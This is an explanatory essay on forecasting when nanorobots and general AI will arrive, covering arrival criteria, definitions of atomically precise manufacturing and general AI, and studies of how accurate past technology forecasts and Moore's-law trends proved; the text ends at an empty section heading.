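# Forecasting when nanorobots and general AI will arrive, compared with computing, biology and genetic engineering

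## What does it mean to forecast when a technology will arrive?

Technology forecasting is estimating what machines, materials and methods people will have, how well these will work and how fast they will spread. Governments and companies use it to plan research and investment. The definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion as separate things to predict. A timing forecast is a statement of when a named technology will exist or be in use.

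Technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed future technology for the US Army Air Forces, and in the following decades the RAND Corporation, an Air Force advisory research institute, developed the Delphi survey. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of everyone's answers and arguments, and each expert may then revise. The rounds continue until the answers settle. In trend extrapolation, which needs no panel, the forecaster extends a measured series, such as the cost of a unit of computation, into the future. This works for as long as the forces behind the series keep operating.

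Nanorobots and general AI are hard to forecast with either method. Nanorobots are programmable machines on the scale of molecules, and general AI could do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Forecasters have been predicting for decades when each will arrive. Computing and genetic engineering are useful comparisons because they also began as speculation and now have products on sale.

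### Five events that people call arrival

"Arrive" can mean at least five things, and forecasters often leave open which one they have in mind:

1. Proof of possibility. Someone observes the underlying effect, or finds that nature already does it.
2. First laboratory demonstration. A device that someone built for the purpose works, however badly.
3. First useful product. Somebody relies on the device for a practical job.
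4. Affordable product. The device costs no more than other ways of doing the same job.
5. Wide use. A large share of the people or firms who could use it do.

The arrival criterion is the observable event that a forecaster picks as the sign that a technology has arrived. The choice can greatly change the arrival date. For the solar cell, the five events span nearly two centuries.

In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel noticed small currents when light fell on metal electrodes in a solution, but he could not explain them. The American inventor Charles Fritts made the first solar cells, from selenium, in 1883. According to *April 25, 1954* (2009), a short history from the American Physical Society (APS), Fritts hoped to compete with Edison's coal-fired power plants, but his cells turned less than 1% of the sunlight into electricity. A practical cell did not arrive until 1954, when Daryl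 Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson of Bell Laboratories used silicon cells to run a toy Ferris wheel and a radio transmitter. Sources differ on how efficient those cells were. APS gives about 6%, while a US Department of Energy timeline gives 4%, rising later to 11%.

The earliest solar price in Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* is $1,865 a watt for 1956, in 2019 dollars. At that price, one of today's rooftop panels would have cost nearly $600,000. The satellite Vanguard I carried solar cells into orbit in 1958, which Our World in Data calls their first practical use. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) describes what is arguably an earlier one, a silicon module that Bell Laboratories built to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955.

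Whether a technology is affordable depends on what it competes with. At $106 a watt in 1976, solar modules already made sense for lighthouses and remote railway crossings, where a connection to the grid is expensive. A company planning a power station would instead compare solar with alternatives such as coal. In 2009, electricity from a large new solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the price from a new coal plant. Over the next ten years, the solar price fell by 89% while the coal price hardly changed, so solar came to compete with coal about 130 years later than Fritts had expected.

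Solar power came into wide use later still. It supplied 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2016, according to Vaclav Smil's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), and about 9% in 2025, based on figures in Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem of definition when they timed 13 technologies from invention to what they call widespread commercialisation. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. They found no agreed definition for any of the stages, and the thresholds for wide use in earlier studies ran from 1% to 50% of a market. They settled on 20% of the peak number in use, or of peak installed capacity for power plants. They dated the invention of solar power to 1954 (not 1839 or 1883) and its market introduction to the first commercial plants feeding the German grid,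 37 years later. Smil had owned a solar calculator for six years by then, but that doesn't make their date wrong, because a calculator and a grid-connected plant are different criteria for arrival. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, so their median indicates how long successful technologies take but can't be used to estimate how often new ideas succeed.

### What counts as a nanorobot

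A nanorobot is a molecular or nanometre-scale machine that carries out programmed tasks. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is often 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across. People use the word "nanorobot" both for things that exist and for things nobody has built.

DNA and protein devices already exist. In DNA origami, researchers design DNA that assembles itself in solution into a chosen three-dimensional shape, and in cells, ribosomes join amino acids into proteins. Cell-repair machines and molecular assemblers are still hypothetical. Cell-repair machines would enter living cells and mend damage molecule by molecule. The molecular assembler, which Eric Drexler proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, would be a tiny mobile device that bonds atoms into stable patterns of the designer's choosing. Such devices could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

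Drexler's later and broader proposal is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which means making useful products with nanoscale machinery that places molecules exactly. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2015 report by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes APM from his earlier proposal. Drexler told the funder's investigators that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. The report also excludes DNA origami from APM because the technique does not allow programmable manufacture of large objects. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described machines that would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Scientists still dispute whether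 such machinery is possible.

"APM" remains a loose term even so. Ben Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* ("EA" is effective altruism), split it into three grades:

- **Core APM**: nanoscale machines, themselves exact to the atom, mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products that are also exact to the atom.
- **Complex APM**: the machinery is highly intricate and very stiff, works in a vacuum at many operations per second, and hands its output to progressively larger assembly systems, so that products can reach a metre or more. Some departures from atomic precision are acceptable.
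- **Consequential APM**: complex APM that makes a wide range of very high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods in three days or less.

Core APM already exists, since ribosomes meet the definition. There are no natural examples of the complex or consequential grades. A forecaster who gives a date for "APM" without naming the grade could therefore mean something that evolved long ago or something that may never be possible. Snodin set the threshold for consequential APM well below Drexler's claims of about $1 a kilogram and three hours, because he thought the lower threshold was more than enough for an extremely powerful technology.

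### What counts as general AI

Definitions of general AI differ widely in what they require. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2016, showed how much a definition can change when a few parameters are varied. In one version, a machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone interested in the job market might instead require 70% of occupations, allow twelve months of training and limit the cost to that of a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a handful of occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require 90th-percentile performance after one month of training, at any cost.

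These could happen many years apart, and Muehlhauser found that published forecasts rarely specified which kind of event they were predicting. Loose definitions are also part of why people can disagree over whether general AI has already arrived. If a definition requires human-level performance in every occupation on a list, a machine will probably be far above human level in most of them by the time it reaches human level in the last one.

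### Developed and unfinished technologies

An unfinished technology is one that people have described but nobody has yet built in a working version that meets its arrival criterion. Computing and genetic engineering are still advancing, but they count as developed because they give forecasters working products, units of measurement such as transistors per chip or letters of DNA read per dollar, and a record of costs to work with. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has decades of data behind it.

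All this is a matter of degree. In 1956 the solar cell had a working product and a unit, the watt, but only one price, which was not enough to show a trend. General AI is somewhere in the middle today. Companies sell AI systems and researchers measure them constantly, but there is no agreed unit for how far they are from doing the full range of human work. Muehlhauser made a related complaint that the extrapolations of his time counted operations per second and so missed advances such as better algorithms. Molecular assemblers offer much less to extrapolate from, with no product and no price. The closest they have to a track record is moving single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, a technique that in Snodin's view had not improved very much since IBM first demonstrated it in 1989.

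In biology, progress in measuring living things, such as reading a DNA sequence, is easier to chart with a cost curve than progress in controlling them, which means getting a cell or a body to do what a designer wants. Snodin's impression of attempts to re-engineer biological machines was that the effects of small changes are hard to predict and that the machines often stop working outside their usual conditions. A fall in the price of reading DNA is therefore not, by itself, evidence about when a cure will arrive.

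### Dates, ranges and probabilities

A single date is the easiest forecast to remember and check, but it hides how unsure the forecaster was. A range with a stated level of confidence shows that uncertainty. In 2016, Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for human-level AI, or 2026 to 2136, and he called even that unstable.

A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Surveys often ask for it together with an early and a late year. Müller and Bostrom, in a survey that Muehlhauser singled out as the best then available, asked the most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. (The 2050 is a median twice over: it is the middle answer among the scientists to a question about each one's own even-odds year.)

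Some technologies have no median arrival date. Snodin's guess at the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle wavered between 20% and 70%. He defines advanced nanotechnology as nanoscale machinery of any design with manufacturing powers at least roughly equal to consequential APM. Whenever his guess falls below 50%, there is no year by which arrival is as likely as not. His median of 2110 therefore assumes that the technology is feasible. Forecasting the probability of arrival by a given date avoids this problem, because that probability can include the chance that the technology never arrives. Snodin's forecast was 4–5% by 2040, which he described as "very made up and not stable".

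A judge can score an arrival forecast only if it includes a criterion for arrival that outsiders can check, a deadline and a probability. In 1954 the *New York Times* wrote that the silicon cell "may mark the beginning of a new era", and no later event could have counted against that. Smil did better in IEEE Spectrum by naming a quantity and a year when he wrote that solar cells might be generating 10% of the world's electricity by 2030. But he wrote "might" instead of giving a probability, so he would not have been wrong if the share had stuck at 5%.

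With a probability in hand the arithmetic is simple. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecaster who gives advanced nanotechnology a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 takes a penalty of 0.0025 if it doesn't arrive and about 0.90 if it does, while one who gives it 50% takes 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A better test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which a person gave a 10% chance did occur. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts whose deadlines have passed, and people who specialise in a single far-off technology may never accumulate enough of them.

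The National Research Council argued that a forecast should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions, not by its accuracy, which nobody can know beforehand. That standard seems fair for the planner who commissioned the forecast. It is less useful for testing whether a method of predicting when technologies will arrive works, which requires comparing the predicted dates with what happened.

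### Forecasting a capability or a solution

Muehlhauser argued that it is probably easier to forecast what a technology will be able to do than how it will do it. For example, forecasters can predict with some confidence how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years, but it is much harder to predict which chip architecture will supply it. He attributed this to stronger economic and other incentives for the capability, since buyers want the computation and care less about the design.

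The solar cell is a good example. Chapin was looking for a way to power telephone systems in remote, humid places, where dry batteries degraded too quickly. He compared several energy sources, chose solar power and found selenium cells too inefficient. Meanwhile Fuller and Pearson were adding impurities to silicon to control its properties as a semiconductor. Pearson dipped a sample in lithium and shone a light on it, and to their surprise the ammeter jumped. But the lithium drifted through the silicon at room temperature, so the team tried other impurities and ended up with arsenic and boron. In 1950 an observer could sensibly have predicted that telephone companies would find a better power source for remote lines, but it would have taken luck to predict that the source would be silicon with arsenic and boron.

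Muehlhauser offered this as a judgement and did not test it against a record of forecasts. The incentive argument also works only if somebody wants the intermediate steps. Snodin doubted that the first few steps towards APM would have many commercial uses, however valuable the later ones might be.

General AI is usually defined as a capability that any method could deliver, whereas the molecular assembler is a particular solution, a device that builds by positioning reactive molecules. If chemists found another way to make cheap, atomically exact goods, a forecast of assemblers would still be wrong. Snodin widened his target from atomically precise manufacturing (APM) to advanced nanotechnology for a similar reason. He guessed that if advanced nanotechnology exists in 2040, there is roughly an 80% chance that it will not look like complex APM.

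## How often have dated technology forecasts come true?

Few researchers have checked old technology forecasts, and those who did used two tests. Some asked whether the technology existed by the deadline, while others asked whether it arrived close to the predicted year, which is harder to get right.

### Forecasts that a technology would exist by a deadline

One of the most famous lists of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It contains 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded.

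Once the century was over, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, gives the five grades:

1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that has come true.
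3. Not yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

Averaging the judges' scores can give odd results. If seven judges choose "Okay" and one chooses "Not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If four choose "Bingo" and four choose "Not yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser also objected to the averaging but guessed that it made little difference to the overall result.

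The four forecasts with the best grades were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. Two of the four with the worst grades were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and power generation, and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

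Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributed the difference to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), an abstract of the same study on Nokia's website, lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. If all nine fields were about the same size, those eight would average about 40%.

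Whether 45% is a poor score overall depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, which they left unclear. They wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those opinions. Muehlhauser is inclined to think they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen.

Muehlhauser's main evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "substantially less likely" and described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the main list's 100 innovations more than an 83% chance. That would make them badly overconfident, even compared with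 untrained people. Muehlhauser cites a review of calibration research in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70–80% of the time.

But someone can agree that something has "a great likelihood" without counting on it. Muehlhauser considers that the phrase might have meant a probability between 65% and 90%, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of such a radical list to come true. The argument from the second list also relies heavily on a loose phrase about betting odds, since the two lists could have overlapped. Even at 65% each, Kahn and Wiener should have expected roughly 60 successes. They were probably overconfident on either reading, but it is hard to say by how much.

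Military forecasts for 2020 did much better on a similar test. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 statements about ground warfare from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields. A technology counted as available if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The graders could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 final scores were 0 or 1.

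The mean score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better than the rest. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap like this would be unlikely to arise by chance, but they didn't think the reasons for it were obvious.

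Before anyone graded the forecasts, Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague and merged similar ones. They also removed conditions, so that "possible, if sufficient progress is made" became a plain claim that the technology would be available. Some of the remaining statements conflict with each other. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another expected no electromagnetic guns on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was almost certain to be counted as correct. Kott and Perconti published their results two years before the deadline, so technologies that had not yet appeared still had a little time to do so.

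### Forecasts of the year

To grade a predicted year, a researcher has to decide how far off it can be and still count as correct. The Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became Bryce, allowed an error in either direction of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 was therefore correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

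Tauri first used this rule in a study of about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues reported the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years for a 20-year forecast compared with 18 months for a five-year one.

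Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best on timing, while expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues therefore concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when.

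In 2012, Tauri extended the work to a larger sample of 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts judged 2,092 specific enough to assess but could establish the outcomes of only 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods were significantly more accurate than a random guess.

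The third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), looked only at forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It covered 435 of them, from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen. Only 128 were about technology, and the rest were about population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Overall, 35% of the forecasts came true within the 30% window, as did 37% of those about technology.

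The table shows the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each. The last two columns cover only events that happened. In the final column, a plus sign means events came later than predicted on average, and a minus sign means earlier.

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Average miss (years) | Average direction (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 | +0.6 |
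| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 | −0.4 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 | −6.3 |

Each method's score depends on a handful of documents, so this ranking is limited evidence of which method works best. One NASA report supplied 19 of the 38 successes for quantitative trends, and a United Nations report on urban and rural population supplied another 17. The qualitative trends all came from another NASA report. The table therefore compares a few groups of authors forecasting different things as much as it compares methods.

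Mullins found no significant difference between time horizons. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and about 37% for longer ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier studies, but it looks different once luck is taken into account. To work out how often a random guess would succeed, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast made $t$ years ahead, the window contains the target year plus $0.3t$ years on each side, so

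$$P(\text{lucky hit}) = \frac{1 + 0.6\,t}{59}$$

This gives a success rate from luck alone of about 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year one. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as luck. The forecasts of more than 20 years did only slightly better than luck, which would have given 23% to 38% depending on their length. The assumption of 59 equally likely years is crude, but any rule that widens the window in proportion to the horizon will make long forecasts look more accurate than they are.

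Mullins's test doesn't support the conclusion that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. The test could only show that a method was clearly worse than guessing, and failing to show this is not evidence that the method was better. Mullins put the chance of a lucky hit at 21%, the average over horizons of 1 to 36 years. Experts were right only 17% of the time in the main test, which left out 12 extreme misses. An appendix includes those misses and gives a p-value of 0.04 for expert opinion, which would make it worse than guessing by the usual 5% standard.

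Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events were about as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. In Mullins's data, this holds only for events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 236 had a date of occurrence from which to calculate a timing error. The other 187 did not, in many cases because the event still hadn't happened. Any of those events that do happen will be later than forecast, so late events would probably eventually outnumber early ones.

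### RAND's 1964 panel and other Delphi surveys

The low score for experts in Mullins's table comes almost entirely from one Delphi survey, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. It supplied 60 of the table's 61 expert forecasts. Mullins's researchers could check those 60 and one other forecast in the report, which used a different method. Eleven of the report's 61 checkable forecasts came true within the window.

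Some of the failed forecasts seemed to predict things that already existed. The panel predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. It also predicted general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against particular bacteria and viruses had been available since the early 1900s. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts. If the panel meant a single treatment against bacteria and viruses in general, the forecast still fails, because nobody has one yet.

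Items like these make the −6.3 years in the table hard to interpret. Taken at face value, the figure means the RAND panel expected things later than they happened. But only 19 expert forecasts had a date to compare, and a forecast of something that already exists will always appear too late.

A much smaller Delphi study did better on a different test. Kott and Perconti report that in 2011 Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. The panel had predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not, and it was right about 13 of the 18. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 20. The design sensibly included events that were not expected to happen, so a panel couldn't score well by predicting that everything on the list would. But the study tells us little about timing, because its only date was the 30-year deadline.

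The TechCast project, a long-running forecasting programme, asked forecasters for the year in which 30% of potential users in industrialised countries would have adopted a technology. For forecasts ten years ahead, the average error was reportedly between one year early and three years late. That is far better than the RAND panel, but the graders apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, so they could have graded the forecasts too generously.

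### How the scoring rule changes the result

The headline figures from these studies range from 14% to 76%, but they are answers to different questions:

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Innovation happened by 2000, in the average view of eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Event happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
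| Mullins | Event happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |

The same forecast can pass one test and fail another. If one of Kahn and Wiener's innovations arrived in 1980, Albright's judges could count it as a success because it happened before 2000. It would fail Tauri's test, which requires a 33-year forecast to come true between about 1990 and 2010. An innovation that arrived in 2005 would pass Tauri's test but fail Albright's. Kott and Perconti call their 0.76 far higher than the 14% from Fye and colleagues, but much of that gap could come from the different tests.

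Graders can also disagree when they use the same list. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, repeating the claim, counted 115 of 147 Kurzweil predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. The blogger Dan Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and judged 7% of the predictions correct.

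Luu's explanation is that Kurzweil habitually rounds up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, it was actually rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil was extending a trend, the method that did best in the Tauri and Bryce studies, but that method can still produce bad forecasts when the forecaster chooses optimistic numbers.

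Andy Hines, who runs the University of Houston's graduate programme in foresight, regraded Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations because Albright's result seemed low to him. He had previously estimated that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate. Grading strictly, he found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by the end of the century, which is close to Albright's figure. He thought another 25% had come close. Counting those as correct would raise the figure to 74%, about the same as Kott and Perconti's score.

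Graders have much of this freedom because forecasts are worded vaguely. Albright's judges agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Leaving out vague forecasts makes grading more reliable, but then the score applies only to people who wrote clearly. Luu found most predictions by the futurists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt too vague to score.

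Even clear forecasts lose information when researchers turn them into claims that are either right or wrong. Under Mullins's rules, "will", "likely" and "probably" all mean that the event will happen, and statements that say "may" or "could" don't count as forecasts. Someone who says "probably" and means 65% should be wrong about a third of the time, but each miss still counts as a failure. The success rates therefore can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Muehlhauser's attempt to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been is the closest any of these evaluations comes to testing calibration.

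A success rate also means little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but most of Caplan's predictions were very conservative. Muehlhauser would have liked a 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 innovations, to show which ones seemed obvious at the time. Communications satellites were already in orbit by then, so predicting that they would broadcast to people's homes may not have seemed very daring. Mullins's random guess provides a baseline, but beating it takes much less knowledge than beating a well-informed contemporary.

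Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts are chosen. Open Philanthropy picked the documents for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, so they are probably better than average. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none of them had a good record. He then added people whose predictions he remembered as good, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. Forecasts can also become famous because they came true. Journalists in 2014 celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for their accuracy, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had measured how accurate they were.

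Some forecasts go unscored because researchers can't establish what happened. Mullins's researchers lacked the time and evidence to check 43% of the forecasts they had judged specific enough to assess. These scores also include no penalty for technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider such misses as serious as predicting something that doesn't happen, because a country could face an enemy with a weapon it had never prepared for.

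### How many of the forecasts were about unfinished technologies

Very little of this evidence concerns anything like a nanorobot or general AI. Neither has its own category among Albright's nine fields, Kott and Perconti's seven types of military technology or Mullins's six subject areas. The robots in Kott and Perconti's list are machines such as unmanned scout vehicles. Many of their other items would add a feature to an existing weapon, such as precision guidance for a mortar round.

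The forecasts most similar to those for nanorobots and general AI did badly. Forecasts of human hibernation, which had no working version in 1967, received two of the four worst grades in Albright's study. In Kott and Perconti's study, the lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons for targets in direct view, which included high-power lasers and electromagnetic guns. These are only a few cases, and the weapons category also included more ordinary items, such as laser-guided tank munitions.

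Fye and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether unfinished technologies are harder to forecast. According to New Space Economy, the maturity of the technology was one of the nine attributes they examined, and it had no significant effect on accuracy. But with a sample of about 300 forecasts, they could easily have missed a real difference, particularly if few of the forecasts concerned very immature technologies. The sample also included only forecasts of events that researchers could check, which would have excluded many of the dates that people have given for molecular assemblers or general AI.

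## Why can progress in computing be forecast years ahead?

Albright credited the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts to trends that were already visible when they wrote. To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster needs the current level of the series, its speed, and the level at which something new becomes possible or worth buying. If the series changes by a steady percentage each year, the calculation is

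$$\text{years left} = \frac{\ln(\text{target level}/\text{current level})}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the series. The arithmetic is easy. It is harder to tell whether the speed will last and how far off the date could be.

### Moore's forecast and its revision

Gordon Moore, research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Packaging then cost far more than the silicon inside it, so fitting more components into one package made each cheaper. But past a certain size, so many chips were defective that the cost per component rose again.

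Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected the number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. Going from 50 to 65,000 takes just over ten doublings, or about ten years at that rate.

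Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) reported that the pace had held, with the complexity of chips approximately doubling every year since their introduction. Moore had been less accurate about how manufacturers would achieve this. In 1965 he calculated that 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch at the line widths already in use. Manufacturers instead narrowed the lines, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's view that capabilities are easier to forecast than the solutions that achieve them.

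Moore then split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", such as using less of the surface for gaps and wiring between components. He saw no reason for the first two trends to slow soon. But the best memory design of 1975 already packed components almost as tightly as possible, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

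That turned out to be too pessimistic. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains that memory chips typically quadrupled in capacity every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. The press adopted the 18-month figure as the popular version of Moore's law. Long forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes 10 years if the count doubles every year, 15 years if it doubles every 18 months and 20 years if it doubles every two years.

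A forecast of components per chip also doesn't predict price. If chipmakers halve the area of a component every three years and silicon costs the same per unit of area, as Flamm assumed, the cost of a component falls by 21% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell faster, by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995, and the rate varied. Memory prices fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, 20% a year from 1985 to 1994 and 64% a year in the late 1990s. The slowdown that Moore had expected in the late 1970s appeared in prices about a decade late.

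### How the industry turned the trend into a timetable

A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and packaging, which come from different companies and have to be ready at about the same time. In 1987 the planners of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers and the US government, began holding workshops to agree on what the industry would need and when. In 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas, with Moore as general chair, and wrote a roadmap covering the next 15 years (Spencer and Seidel 2004, *International Technology Roadmaps*).

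For the 1994 edition of the roadmap, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on how fast progress would slow, so the organisers kept the assumption. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which semiconductor research to fund.

Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because components per chip had been growing exponentially for more than 25 years before the first SEMATECH workshop. Chipmakers also moved faster than planned. The 1994 American roadmap scheduled 130-nanometre features for 2004, but Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, lists them under 2001. (The ITRS, or International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, replaced the American roadmap.) A shared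 schedule probably helped suppliers coordinate, while competition gave each company a reason to beat it.

Roadmap figures mix predictions with goals. Kahng lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the roadmap process. Engineers called a requirement with no known solution a "red brick". The date attached to a red brick is when a solution must exist for the trend to continue, and it isn't evidence that anyone will find one.

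### Experience curves

Moore's law relates progress to time. An experience curve relates it to production, so that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. Wright proposed the relationship in 1936. If the first unit costs $c_1$ and manufacturers have made $x$ units so far, the cost of the next one is approximately

$$c(x) = c_1\,x^{-b}$$

Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. With $b = 0.32$, for example, cost falls by 20% per doubling.

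Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output, gives a date only if the forecaster also predicts how much people will buy. If cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate $g$, cost falls at the steady rate $bg$ per year, as in Moore's law, so past data don't easily distinguish the two laws. Nagy and colleagues compared them in 2013 and found them roughly tied as forecasting methods. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in the vast majority of cases the two methods miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

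The cause of falling costs matters to anyone trying to change when a technology becomes cheap. If producing more solar panels lowers their cost, a government can make them cheap sooner by buying more of them early. If costs fall for other reasons, and people buy more because the price is lower, early purchases have much less effect. Methods that assume different causes can forecast equally well.

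### How far off a trend forecast is likely to be

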